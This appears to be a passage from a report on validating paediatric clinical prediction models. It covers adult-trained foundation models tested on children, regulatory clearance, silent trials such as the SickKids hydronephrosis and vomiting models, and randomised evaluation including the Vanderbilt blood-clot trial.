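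In *Self-supervised machine learning using adult inpatient data produces effective models*, Lemmon, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a self-supervised model on adult inpatients and tested it on children older than 28 days. Its mean AUROC across 11 outcomes was 0.902, compared with 0.868 for logistic regression models trained on children (difference 0.034, 95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.057).

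This result often surprises people because adult imaging models have done so badly in children. But the adult model also used a more powerful technique than the children's model, so the study can't show that adult records are as useful as children's. It does show that a hospital should not assume a simple model trained on children will beat a sophisticated one trained on adults.

Guo and colleagues' later study comes closer to separating the two effects. They took a model that Stanford Medicine had trained on 2.57 million patients and tested it on eight outcomes at SickKids, including death, long stays and abnormal blood results. They also tested one trained on the Boston hospital's records, almost all of them from adults. In every case they fitted a small final model to the Toronto children's outcomes, so "as supplied" in the table still involves some local training. The averages for the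 Boston model and the foundation model built at SickKids are calculated from the published results for each outcome.

| Model tested on SickKids inpatients | Mean AUROC as supplied | After further training on SickKids records |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional model built at SickKids | 0.855 | – |
| Foundation model from Boston (adults) | 0.851 | 0.886 |
| Foundation model from Stanford | 0.880 | 0.901 |
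| Foundation model built at SickKids | 0.899 | – |

The model built on children's records did better than the adult model as supplied (0.899 versus 0.851), when both used roughly the same method. Further training on local records closed much of that gap for the Boston model and all of it for the Stanford one. The three models also came from hospitals with different coding systems and amounts of data, so age may not explain the whole difference.

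The Stanford model as supplied had a lead over the conventional one that was not statistically significant, and about two-thirds of that lead came from a single outcome, low blood sodium. Only 92 children in the Toronto group had that outcome, and the conventional model's AUROC for it had an interval of 0.58 to 0.96. After further training, the Stanford model's lead was significant. The conventional model was still the best at predicting long stays (0.866 against 0.839 for the adapted Stanford model), perhaps because length of stay depends heavily on how each hospital works.

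In practice, hospitals with little data gain the most. With 128 labelled patients per outcome, half of whom had the event, the adapted Stanford model matched the average AUROC of the conventional model trained on every available example. A children's hospital might collect 64 cases of a rare complication in a few years, but collecting a thousand could take decades.

Later studies show that borrowing data or models doesn't always help. *Benchmarking of pre-training strategies for electronic health record foundation models* tested ways of predicting heart problems after doxorubicin, a cancer drug. Self-supervised training on a larger group raised AUROC only from 0.64 to 0.65, while training to predict heart problems in that group raised it to 0.70. These results are not specific to children. For medical images, *PSAT* (2025) found that adapting adult models to children usually made the models'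 outlines of body structures significantly better. But when the researchers fine-tuned an adult model with training settings designed for children, it essentially failed to learn.

#### The case for training only on children

Neeley, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *TEDDY* that childhood disease is not a smaller version of adult disease. Some conditions, such as complications of prematurity, have no adult counterpart. Others, such as asthma, often begin in childhood, so adult records do not show how they first appear. Children's records also contain many vaccinations and routine checks that reveal little about illness, and a model has to learn to separate these from signs of disease.

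Chanci and colleagues note that many foundation models sort measurements into bands, such as low, normal and high, using limits calculated from the whole population. If most of that population is adult, nearly every healthy baby's heart rate could fall in the top band, and the model could not tell 130 beats a minute from 190. Their model, PedsFM, keeps the exact number instead.

Both arguments are plausible, but neither study tests them by comparing against a model trained on adult records. TEDDY was trained on the diagnoses of 1.6 million children at Texas Children's Hospital. Its median AUROC for predicting the first appearance of 797 conditions was 0.72, compared with 0.63 for the best alternative, which used the same children's records. It also beat a general-purpose language model at predicting asthma (0.79 against 0.63), but that model had not been specially trained on patient records.

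PedsFM was trained on 65,228 hospital stays that included intensive care, at three US hospitals. When it predicted early death with no training for that task, its AUROC was 0.868, well below the 0.952 of a conventional model trained on children from the same hospitals. It beat the conventional model at predicting four abnormal blood results, but it made those predictions when staff took the sample, a median of 29 minutes before the result arrived, so a doctor would gain little time. A simple classifier built on PedsFM's internal summary of each child came close to the conventional model at predicting early death, and did better than it when there were few labelled examples.

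The best current evidence favours adapting a model developed elsewhere with local children's records over using it unchanged. It does not show that the model must originally have been trained only on children. The evidence is less certain for newborns, because Lemmon and colleagues excluded babies up to 28 days old.

### What regulatory clearance tells a buyer

In the United States, the first question is whether the tool is legally a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act excludes decision support software from the definition of a device only if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as an ECG. It must work with medical information about a patient or general medical knowledge. It must support a health professional, not a patient or parent. And it must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so they don't have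 to rely mainly on the software.

A program that reads X-rays is therefore a device, while a reminder that a vaccine is due usually is not. The last condition is the hardest to judge for machine learning, since a doctor can't easily review how hundreds of variables produced a score. A buyer should ask the supplier whether the tool is a device and why. *The pediatric AI readiness framework* (Sezgin and Boch, 2026) adds that the hospital's contract with the supplier is an essential safeguard in either case.

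Clearance is also weaker evidence than many buyers assume. Brewster, Nagy and colleagues (2024), in *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 876 devices that reached the US market by March 2024. All but 23 used the 510(k) pathway, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Of the 149 devices labelled for use in children, the public documents show the following:

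| Did the validation data include children? | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 28 | 18.8% |
| No, adults only | 22 | 14.8% |
| Not reported | 99 | 66.4% |

Sezgin and Boch cite this study by Brewster and colleagues for the claim that only 19% of cleared paediatric devices used paediatric *training* data. They misread it, because the study examined the data used to test the devices. It also doesn't show that the other 81% went untested in children. If every company that gave no information had included children, the share tested in children would be 85%. The study does establish that buyers usually can't tell from the public documents whether a device was tested in children, and that at least 22 devices are labelled for children based on tests in adults.

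*FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) extended the count to November 2024 and covered 952 devices. Only 42 had labels that specifically covered patients aged 17 or under, and five of those were exclusively for children. Another 102 had a general label such as "all ages", and none of these listed a registered clinical trial where a buyer could check whether children took part. The labels of 565 devices did not mention age.

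The hospital needs to check which ages "paediatric" covers, because the FDA counts anyone under 22 as a paediatric patient for devices. Zapotoczny and colleagues found 116 devices with a label that included people under 22, but 74 of these were for people aged 18 or over. US labelling rules for devices, unlike those for drugs, contain no instructions on how to state age.

European rules bring more decision support under medical device law. Vrijlandt, Janssen and colleagues describe the rules as of March 2026 in *Developing Clinical Decision (Support) Systems Combining the Scientific and Regulatory Perspective*. Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. An independent organisation called a notified body must approve it before it can carry the CE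 mark. Hospitals may legally use both certified and uncertified tools during a transition period that lasts until 2028. After that, they must check the certificate themselves. The EU AI Act also requires risk management, transparency and human oversight for many health tools.

The CE mark doesn't confirm that a tool is scientifically valid, because the regulation doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be. Vrijlandt and colleagues compare three tools for infections in children. One of them, the Feverkidstool, estimates the risk of serious bacterial infection in feverish children and obtained its class IIa certificate in 2024. All three tools had support from randomised trials and from external validation in more than one country. Their developers chose to do that work, and another product could carry the same mark with much less evidence.

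A buyer can ask the supplier for details the certificate leaves out: how many children were in the validation data, how many events there were in each age band, which hospitals the children came from and which software version was tested. If the supplier can't answer, the hospital should treat its local validation as the tool's first test in children and set its limits accordingly.

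## Running the tool silently on live patients

Local validation uses records that an analyst extracts after the children have gone home. In a silent trial, the hospital connects the model to its live data and scores patients as they arrive, but hides the scores from the staff who treat them. It later compares the scores with what happened to the children. Nobody acts on the scores during the trial, so a faulty model can fail without harming a patient. Campanella, Croken and colleagues report in *STEP* (2026) that a recent scoping review found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. That count covers all of medicine, so it is small compared with the number of published models.

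### Faults that appear only in live use

Some data reach the record later than their time stamps suggest. Suppose a nurse measures a child's blood pressure at 10:00 and enters it at 10:40. A live model that runs at 10:15 doesn't have the reading, but an analyst who sorts past records by time of measurement gives it to the model. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, describe this problem at SickKids in Toronto and suggest using the time of entry instead. An analyst can do this only if the record system stores both times.

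Live data can also fail to arrive. Tweedy and colleagues ran P-WIN, their intensive care model, silently in Philadelphia for 90 days. The software requested new data from the record system every 30 minutes and, when a request failed, used the most recent values it had saved. The model can then still produce scores, but a child who is getting worse may look stable, so an evaluator should record how often requests fail and how old the saved values are.

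Other faults have nothing to do with the model's accuracy. The software may overlook an eligible child, lose its link to a file store or crash halfway through a calculation. A correct score may also arrive too late to use. Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2022), in *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment*, timed the software that prepares bedside monitor signals for a SickKids intensive care model. Half the batches took 4.6 seconds or less, but one in ten took more than 64. A minute's delay probably doesn't matter for a warning that comes an hour ahead, but the example shows why evaluators should report the slowest times as well as the median.

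### Setting up the trial

Before the trial starts, the hospital records the exact version of the model, the threshold and the code that prepares the data, and it changes none of them during the trial. If the team has to repair a fault, it should count results only from the date of the repair, because the earlier results came from a different system.

Next, the team checks that the live software does the same calculations as the version that passed local validation. Tonekaboni and colleagues do this by replaying old monitor signals through the live software and comparing the results with those of the original program. A replay can reveal programming errors, but not changes in the data now coming from the wards. The team should therefore also compare the inputs the model received for a few current patients with what a nurse sees on the screen.

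The scores go into a database that the treating staff can't open and that logs everyone who does. The people who decide whether a child had the outcome shouldn't see the scores either, since a high score could influence a borderline judgement.

The hospital sets its pass criteria before the first live score. For the emergency department sepsis alert specified earlier, they could be:

| Measure | Pass mark |
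|---|---|
| Eligible children who receive a score | At least 99% |
| Scores delivered within five minutes of the due time | At least 98% |
| Vital signs missing when the model runs | No more than 5 percentage points above the rate in past records |
| Children flagged per day | No more than 15 on average |
| Sensitivity | At least 85%, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval at 75% or higher |

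These numbers are illustrative. The team needs the children's outcomes only to calculate sensitivity, so it can check the other four measures within the first weeks and stop early if the data feed is broken.

#### Planning for a dangerous finding

A silent trial can reveal that a child is in danger. For example, a reviewer who checks outcomes each week might find that a child with a high score went home with an untreated infection. The protocol should name a senior clinician, outside the research team, whom the reviewer must call the same day. That clinician reads the child's record and contacts the family or treating doctor if the record justifies it, regardless of the score. The team reports such cases separately, because the trial has changed the child's care.

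Phoning the ward about every very high score would mean the trial was no longer silent. If most flags are false, as they were for every deterioration alert described so far, the calls would also take doctors away from other patients to check the output of an untested tool. The protocol can still allow calls about findings that a specialist can confirm immediately, such as a collapsed lung on an X-ray.

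Some dangerous findings are about how the hospital works rather than about a particular child. If the trial team finds that blood results reach the record two hours late, doctors are also getting them late, and the hospital should fix the delay without waiting for the trial to end.

Ethics boards often waive consent for silent trials. The SickKids board waived it for the intensive care trial because the trial did not alter care and asking every family was impractical. The board in Philadelphia also waived consent for P-WIN.

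### Asking clinicians when the record has no good label

The SickKids intensive care model is hard to test because hospital records don't show which children were at risk of deteriorating. Its developers trained it on cardiac arrests, which are only one of the ways a child can get worse. As with early sepsis alerts, a correct warning can also count as a false alarm if staff prevent the event. Tonekaboni and colleagues therefore planned a six-month trial in which clinicians would judge the risk at the bedside. The unit has 42 beds and admits about 200 patients a month, so the trial could cover up to 1,200 children.

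The evaluators are medical trainees who work in the unit but aren't responsible for patients while they take part. At the bedside, a trainee scans the patient's code and records a risk category before the tablet shows the model's risk curve. The trainee then drags the latest point to a level that seems more sensible and can type a reason. The researchers plan to use these notes to learn which complications the model misses, and to compare its performance by age group and the family's first language.

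The order of the first two steps is sensible because people tend to adjust their estimates towards a number they have just seen. However, the protocol measures the model's performance over time using the dragged point, which the trainee sets after seeing the model's curve. This will probably make the model look better than it is. The first estimate is a fairer comparison, although agreement with it shows only that the model's risk estimates are similar to the trainees', not that they are accurate. The paper is a plan and reports no trial results.

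### The hydronephrosis model

The best-documented paediatric silent trial, of a tool for children with hydronephrosis, found a fault that would have made the tool worthless. Hydronephrosis is a swelling of the kidney that often resolves without treatment, but some children have an obstruction and need surgery. Doctors usually repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years. They may also order a renogram, a nuclear scan that exposes the child to radiation and can involve a needle in a vein and a urinary catheter.

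*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a SickKids model meant to spare some children these tests. It estimates the probability that a kidney is obstructed from two ultrasound views. The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if surgeons eventually operated on it. They had 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children and tested the model on a random fifth of them. They chose a threshold intended to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys, then ran the model silently in the clinic from August to December 2020.

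| Test | AUROC | AUPRC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past data | 0.90 | 0.58 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, original model | 0.50 | 0.26 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, age and side added | 0.51 | 0.26 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, file format also matched | 0.85 | 0.67 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, retrained model with age and side | 0.91 | 0.52 | 97% | 54% |
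| Second silent trial, retrained model with images only | 0.92 | 0.52 | 99% | 52% |

In the first trial, the model flagged every kidney. Its sensitivity therefore rose to 100%, which on its own would have looked like an improvement. The AUPRC of 0.26 was what a model with no skill would get, since 136 of the 523 scans (26%) were of obstructed kidneys. The 95% confidence interval for AUROC ran from 0.50 to 0.50. Random scores would have given an interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.56, so a width of zero suggests that nearly every scan got the same score.

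#### Finding the fault

The team suspected that three differences between the silent trial and the past data explained the model's poor performance. The children in the trial were younger (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side (42%, compared with 36%), and the images looked different. The researchers gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney, but AUROC rose only to 0.51.

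Kwong and colleagues then noticed that the old images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Applying the same cropping and brightness adjustments to the PNG files did not help. When they saved the prepared images as JPEG files and read them back in, AUROC rose to 0.85, or 0.84 without age and side. They do not explain why the format mattered so much. JPEG compression discards some fine detail, and software can also read pixel values from the two formats on different scales.

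Replaying old scans would have missed this fault because they were already JPEG files. Counting alerts would have found it within days, without waiting for any operations. The model's published error rates imply that it flagged about 38% of scans in the past data, or 47% if obstruction was as common as in the silent trial. Even at 47%, the chance that a correctly working model would flag ten unrelated children in a row is less than one in a thousand.

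#### Why only the second trial is an independent test

The AUROC of 0.85 comes from the same 523 scans that the team used to find the fault. The researchers tried several changes and kept the one that worked on those scans, so the first silent trial became a tuning set. They then added its scans to the training data, so it could no longer serve as a test. The second silent trial contained 711 new scans from 202 children, none of which the team had used to repair or retrain the model. Its AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.92 are therefore the only ones here that estimate how the final model performs on live patients. AUPRC was lower than in the repaired first trial (0.52 compared with 0.67) because obstruction was less common (11% of scans compared with 26%).

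The second trial also showed that the model did as well without age and side as inputs, so a hospital could leave them out.

Even this test's confidence intervals are too narrow, because Kwong and colleagues treated repeated scans of the same child as independent. The 75 obstructed scans came from only 28 children, and the published interval for sensitivity is 93% to 100%. If the model had caught 27 of 28 independent cases, the interval would be 82% to 99%. Kwong and colleagues also don't state whether any child took part in both trials, which is possible because these children return every few months.

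The threshold was also less well chosen than the AUROC suggests. The model flagged 97% of obstructed scans, above the intended 90%, but it flagged 46% of unobstructed scans, compared with 31% in the past data. About four in five flags were false. A higher threshold might have spared more children a renogram, but the team would need to test it on new patients.

Sensitivity was at least 95% in every subgroup that had obstructed kidneys, but only six obstructed scans were of girls, and a model that detects all six could still have a true sensitivity of about 60%. Kwong and colleagues state that specificity was above 50% in every subgroup, but their table gives 48% for left-sided hydronephrosis. They did not report results by age, and 71 of the 75 obstructed scans were of children under two.

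The trial also tested whether the tool would suit the clinic. Users with no training could get a prediction in less than a minute. Of 44 patients and families who answered a questionnaire, 77% most wanted to know whether the child would need surgery, which is what the model estimates. About a third did not support the use of AI in their care, mainly because they feared losing contact with the doctor or knew too little about AI. The team hadn't validated the questionnaire, but learned from the answers what to explain to families before a clinical trial.

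### Comparing live results with past ones

A second SickKids model performed almost as well on live patients as on past data. *Development and prospective evaluation of a machine learning model to predict vomiting* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which predicts which children admitted for cancer treatment or a stem cell transplant will vomit. It runs at 8:30 on the morning after admission and covers the next 96 hours. The researchers compared logistic regression with two methods that build decision trees, training each on cancer and transplant patients alone and on all the hospital's inpatients. The best version used decision trees and 2,859 variables and was trained on all inpatients.

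| | Past data | Silent trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | June 2018 to February 2024 | May to August 2024 |
| Admissions | 7,408 | 340 |
| AUROC (95% interval) | 0.730 (0.694–0.765) | 0.716 (0.649–0.784) |

The drop of 0.014 is small, but with only 340 live admissions, the true drop could be as large as about 0.09. An AUROC near 0.72 is modest, but the model may still be useful if it prompts a pharmacist to review the child's anti-sickness drugs. SickKids' *Vomiting Prevention in Children With Cancer* describes the clinical trial that followed.

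#### The programme behind the vomiting model

SickKids developed the vomiting model within PREDICT, a programme it launched in 2023 to build, test and maintain models from its own records. According to Yan and colleagues, the programme takes on a project only if a clinician is willing to lead it and knowing a child's risk would change care. The outcome must also be important, fairly common and measurable in the record. Vomiting qualified because it is among the most dreaded effects of cancer treatment and many children do not receive the drugs that guidelines recommend.

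The programme's models use SEDAR, a store of hospital data arranged in 18 standard tables, for both training and live predictions. Because past and live data come through the same route, a mismatch like the one between JPEG and PNG files is less likely. This may be why the vomiting model's performance held up, although comparing two models that do such different tasks can't prove it. SEDAR updates once a day, which suits a prediction made each morning but would be too slow for an hourly sepsis alert.

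Before a silent trial, the PREDICT team shows clinicians how many alerts to expect at several thresholds. In the team's hypothetical example, a model that suggests palliative care consultations produces about 7 alerts a month at a strict threshold and 49 at a looser one. The silent trial then shows whether the model produces as many alerts on the wards as it did on past data. After the trial, the clinical team decides whether the model is accurate and useful enough to go live.

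#### Other paediatric silent trials

A tool's live results are sometimes worse than its developers suggest. Rigny and colleagues ran their random forest for predicting heart patients' length of stay silently at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London for six months, on 1,052 admissions. They describe the results as consistent with the earlier test, but accuracy fell from 88% to 78%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the 95% intervals (roughly 84–92% and 75–80%) don't overlap. A change in the mix of long and short stays can't explain the whole drop either, because the share the model identified correctly fell from 91% to 82% for long stays and from 79% to 70% for short stays.

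P-WIN produced 0.21 alerts per patient-day on live patients, compared with 0.20 on past data. Its sensitivity was 73%, compared with 80% before, but the live interval of 64% to 81% includes the earlier figure. The events it missed came a median of 25 hours after admission, compared with 151 hours for those it caught. This may be because new patients have few measurements on file. A hospital could keep its existing checks in place for a child's first day.

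A silent trial also allows a direct comparison with current practice, since staff carry on as usual. In Philadelphia, clinical teams meet every 12 hours to name the children they consider at high risk. In those meetings, the teams identified 23% of the events the researchers counted. They were also looking for some problems the model was not designed to predict, so the comparison is not entirely fair to them.

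### How long the trial must run

The number of events determines how long a trial has to run. Suppose a model catches 90% of events. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity and the admissions needed if 1% of children have an event.

| Events caught | 95% interval for sensitivity | Admissions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70–97% | 2,000 |
| 45 of 50 | 79–96% | 5,000 |
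| 90 of 100 | 83–94% | 10,000 |

A hospital with 10,000 admissions a year would need about ten weeks for the first row and a full year for the last. After ten weeks, it could not tell a model that misses 3% of events from one that misses 30%, but it would have a good estimate of alerts per day, because nearly every child contributes to that figure.

If the sepsis alert caught 85 of 100 cases, the interval for its sensitivity would be 77% to 91%, and the lower end would just meet the pass mark of 75%. With only 50 cases, the alert would be unlikely to pass even if its true sensitivity were 85%. If sepsis developed in 0.37% of visits, as in the large US study of emergency departments, a department with 40,000 eligible visits a year would see 100 cases in about eight months.

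The trial must also last long enough for the outcomes to happen. The vomiting team knew each result four days after the prediction, but a trial of a model that predicts death within six months has to continue for six months after the last patient joins. Follow-up time was probably a problem for the hydronephrosis model too, because a child who hasn't had surgery by the end of the study may still need it later.

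Small hospitals may not reach 100 events in a reasonable time. They can run the same frozen model at several hospitals and combine the results, if they also check each hospital's data feed separately. Otherwise, they can accept a wide interval and begin using the tool with a cautious response, such as having a nurse make an extra check on top of the existing ones. If they instead extend the trial for years, patients, equipment and treatment may change before it ends.

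### When staff learn from a hidden model

The scores in a silent trial can influence care even if nobody consults them about a particular patient. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* reports that Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner who leads the hospital's hydronephrosis clinic and oversaw the model, began to anticipate during the silent phase how the model would classify a scan. Over three years, the share of children with hydronephrosis whom she sent for an invasive nuclear scan fell from 80% to 58%.

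The research team published the case in *NEJM AI* under a title that begins *When the Model Trains You* (Medical Xpress, 2024). They call the effect induced belief revision and say a clinician may develop new intuitions either by collecting and labelling the training data or by repeatedly seeing scans alongside the model's predictions.

SickKids calls the change a direct result of exposure to the model and reports that nothing else in Rickard's practice changed. Observing one clinician can't establish the cause. Rickard also gained three more years of experience, and the children referred to the clinic may have had milder swelling. A comparison with colleagues who saw similar children but never saw the model would be much stronger evidence. The referral figures also can't show that children benefited, because fewer scans are an improvement only if no obstruction is missed. The case does show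 that practice can change considerably while a model is supposed to have no effect, so other hospitals have reason to look for similar changes.

This contamination can inflate the model's measured accuracy. The hydronephrosis label depends on a decision to operate, so if clinicians' judgements of scans move closer to the model's predictions, the labels will match those predictions more often even though the model hasn't improved. Contamination can also hide a real benefit in a later clinical trial. If a tool could reduce the share of children scanned from 80% to 58%, but staff are already scanning only 58% when the trial starts, the trial will find no effect.

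Kwong and colleagues report that the clinical team in the silent trial was blinded to the predictions, which separate researchers recorded. This separation is hard to maintain in a small specialty, where the person who knows most about the disease is often needed both to treat the children and to build the model. It could also fail in the intensive care protocol, because trainees see the model's predictions and may later treat patients in the same unit.

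A hospital can reduce the risk of contamination, in which clinicians see the tool's scores and change their decisions, by giving the technical work to people who don't treat the patients concerned. It should also plot the monthly rates of the decisions the tool is meant to change, such as referrals for scans, starting at least a year before the trial. If a rate shifts only among clinicians who have seen the scores, contamination is the likely cause. If it shifts among everyone, or began to shift before the tool was running, the hospital should look for another explanation.

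## Testing whether the tool changes care

A silent trial can show that a model predicts events in live patients, but not that its predictions help them. For a child to benefit, a clinician has to see the output in time, learn something from it and act on it, and the action has to work. A correct deterioration alert adds nothing if the nurse is already watching the child closely, and it comes too late if the intensive care team is already at the bedside. Sometimes no proven treatment exists. Faustino and Raffini (2017), in *Prevention of Hospital-Acquired Venous Thromboembolism in Children*, report that randomised trials had not shown that drugs prevent clots caused by central venous catheters, the most important risk factor for clots in children. An accurate clot alert could therefore fail to prevent any clots.

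### What to measure

A tool can change what clinicians do, how care is delivered and what happens to children. For the emergency department sepsis alert specified earlier, evaluators could record how often nurses respond to a flag, how long flagged children wait for a senior doctor, and how many children develop organ failure. Waiting times usually change sooner than outcomes, and evaluators need fewer patients to detect the change. But a shorter wait for antibiotics helps only the children who need them, so evaluators should also measure outcomes and unnecessary treatment.

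Kandaswamy, Knake and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric Predictive Artificial Intelligence Implemented in Clinical Practice from 2010 to 2021*, found 17 studies of machine-learning tools that had given patient-specific advice in children's care. Twelve (71%) reported better process measures, such as faster or more appropriate care, and two reported no improvement. For clinical outcomes, four studies reported an improvement over controls, five found no difference and one found poor results. Two more reported benefits without a formal comparison. These counts total 12, but only ten studies reported clinical outcomes, so some were probably counted twice. Two of the 17 also appear to be papers about the same Dutch trial.

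Only five studies (about 30%) measured human performance (how the people using the tool did their work). If a tool in one of the other 12 studies made no difference, readers would struggle to tell whether staff ignored it, misunderstood it or followed it to no effect.

### Choosing a comparison

To know what a tool changed, a hospital has to estimate what would have happened without it. There are four common ways to do this.

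| Design | What the hospital compares | Main remaining bias |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise patients | Children whose alerts staff see, and children whose alerts stay hidden | Staff treat both groups and may apply what they learn to everyone, which hides a benefit |
| Randomise wards or clinicians | Wards or clinicians with the tool, and those without | If there are few of them, the groups can differ by chance in patients or skill |
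| Staggered introduction | Wards before and after they get the tool, in a random order | More children have the tool in later months, so a seasonal change can look like an effect |
| Before and after | The year after launch and the year before | Anything else that changed can look like an effect |

Two Dutch trials of decision support for feverish children used different designs. de Vos-Kerkhof, Nijman and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of a Clinical Decision Model for Febrile Children at Risk*, randomised 439 individual children at one emergency department. van de Maat, Peeters and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of a clinical decision rule to guide antibiotic prescription in children*, tested a rule about antibiotics in suspected chest infections by introducing it in stages, a design called a stepped-wedge trial. According to *Clinical prediction models for serious infections in children*,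 neither tool had a substantial effect on children's outcomes or on total antibiotic prescribing. The antibiotic rule did reduce prescriptions for children at low to intermediate risk and was no worse than usual care.

Randomising wards or clinicians reduces contamination but requires more patients, because children treated by the same people tend to have similar outcomes. The number of patients has to rise by this factor:

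1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of patients per ward or clinician, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of variation in outcomes that lies between wards or clinicians. If the ICC is 0.01 and each clinician sees 91 patients, the trial needs 1.9 times as many patients as one that randomises individuals. With 500 children per ward, the trial needs six times as many. A single children's hospital can seldom recruit that many patients for a trial of a rare outcome, so it has to work with other hospitals or accept one of the weaker designs. CONSORT-AI covers reporting for full trials, and DECIDE-AI covers it for small early tests in live care.

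### The Vanderbilt blood-clot trial

*Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a prediction model could help doctors prevent clots that form during a hospital stay. It is the largest randomised trial in this report to test a prediction model only in young patients. The trial ran at Vanderbilt University Medical Center's children's hospital in Nashville for 15 months, from November 2020 to January 2022, and covered inpatients under 22, including newborns.

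The model uses 11 factors:

- age
- a history of cancer
- a history of clots
- a central venous catheter
- surgery
- a blood gas test
- a cardiology consultation
- an infectious disease consultation
- the first lactate result
- the concentration of haemoglobin in the red blood cells
- the variation in red cell size

Several of these reflect doctors' concern as well as the child's condition. Staff did not measure lactate in 65% of stays, so the software filled in a standard value of 1.3 mmol/L.

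When a doctor ordered an admission, the record system randomly assigned the stay to usual care or to the tool, without showing staff the assignment. The model calculated each child's risk daily in both groups. If the risk reached 2.5% in the tool group, a haematologist read the child's record and decided whether a preventive dose of heparin, a blood-thinning drug, was suitable. The haematologist then phoned or visited the child's doctors with a recommendation, without giving them the predicted probability. The researchers excluded 411 stays in which children were already taking a blood thinner, leaving 17,427.

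Clots developed in 58 of 8,710 stays with usual care (0.7%) and 77 of 8,717 with the tool (0.9%). The tool group had 2.2 more clots per 1,000 stays (95% confidence interval, 0.4 fewer to 4.8 more). Chance could explain this difference, but any benefit within the interval is very small. An analysis of each child's first admission gave similar results. Doctors used preventive drugs more often with the tool, in 2.7% of stays compared with 1.8%.

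#### Where the advice stopped

Few of the children the model flagged received the drug.

| Step in the tool group | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| The predicted risk reached 2.5% | 974 |
| A haematologist reviewed the record | 490 |
| The haematologist recommended the drug | 287 |
| The child's doctors started it | 74 |

The haematologists did not review about half the flagged stays because they did not work on the trial at weekends or on holidays. They judged another 203 children unsuitable, for example because of prematurity, planned surgery or a risk of bleeding. The children's own doctors followed 25.8% of the recommendations. They often declined because the child was about to go home, they expected to remove the catheter within a day, or another specialist objected. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI predicts blood clot risk in hospitalized children* (2023) adds that the doctors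 feared a major bleed.

Walker and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit mainly to this low acceptance, but it can't be the whole explanation. Only 16 of the 77 clots in the tool group occurred in the 287 stays for which a haematologist recommended the drug. If every doctor had accepted the recommendation and the drug had prevented all 16, there would still have been 61 clots, compared with 58 under usual care. The trial was designed to detect a fall of about 40%, from 10 clots per 1,000 stays to 6. The stays with a recommendation accounted for only 21% of the clots, so even a perfect drug could not have produced a fall that large.

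The doctors' caution was also more reasonable than the low acceptance rate suggests. Of the 74 treated children, three had minor bleeds and none had a major one, but the true rate of major bleeding could still be as high as about 5%. Among the children recommended for treatment, 5.6% developed a clot, so a drug that halved this risk would prevent about three clots per 100 children. Walker and colleagues cite earlier studies in which serious bleeding was unlikely, but their own trial was too small to settle the question.

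Clots developed in 9.5% of the children who received the recommended drug and in 4.2% of those whose doctors declined it. This does not show that the drug caused clots, because the doctors chose whom to treat and may have accepted the advice for the sickest children. The number of clots was also small, with seven in one group and nine in the other.

#### What the trial says about the model

The usual-care group gives a fair test of the model, because nobody acted on its predictions there. The model flagged 50 of the 58 children who developed a clot (86%) at some point in their stay, with a specificity of 90% and an AUROC of 0.80. About 5% of flagged stays ended in a clot, or roughly one in 19. The model therefore did much of what its developers intended, but the service built around it failed. The service reviewed records only on weekdays and offered a treatment that was often unsuitable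 and had weak evidence behind it.

A later Vanderbilt trial addresses some of this in adults. *AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Hospital-Acquired Venous Thromboembolism* (Walsh, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to alert doctors only about high-risk patients who are not already receiving preventive treatment and have no known reason to avoid it. Doctors should see fewer alerts they cannot act on. The evidence for preventive drugs is stronger in adults than in children, so a positive result would not show that the same alert works on a children's ward.

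### The SickKids vomiting study

SickKids is testing its model for predicting vomiting during cancer treatment by comparing one year with the next. The model had an AUROC of about 0.72 in its silent trial. According to the trial registration (NCT06886451), SickKids plans to enrol 1,332 children in a single group. Each morning, pharmacists receive a list of the children the model rates as high-risk and a report on each child's planned chemotherapy, current anti-sickness drugs and recent vomiting. They then discuss treatment with the medical team, using a care pathway based on clinical guidelines.

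The main outcome is whether the child vomits within 96 hours of the prediction. The researchers will also count vomiting episodes, measure how often care follows the pathway, and record the number and cost of anti-sickness drugs. The drug count matters because a fall in vomiting would be less impressive if many more children needed extra medicines to achieve it.

If vomiting falls, the model will be only one possible reason. Doctors may start using a better anti-sickness drug, or more children may receive chemotherapy that causes less vomiting. Nurses may also record vomiting differently once they know about the study. The care pathway and the pharmacists' extra attention could reduce vomiting even if the model's predictions were useless. *Pharmacist run chemotherapy induced nausea and vomiting management protocol improves patient outcomes* describes a programme in which pharmacists managed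 46 patients under a fixed protocol. The rate of complete response to anti-sickness drugs rose from 65% to more than 90% in six months. That study was also a before-and-after comparison, but it shows how large a change can follow a new pharmacy service.

The SickKids team could narrow down the explanations by running the model on the previous year's records, then comparing vomiting before and after the launch separately for high-risk and low-risk children. If vomiting fell equally in both groups, a new drug or a change in recording would be a likely cause. If it fell only among high-risk children, the new service probably helped. To test whether the model itself added anything, the hospital would need to give pharmacists an equally long list of children chosen by a simple rule, such as the type of chemotherapy.

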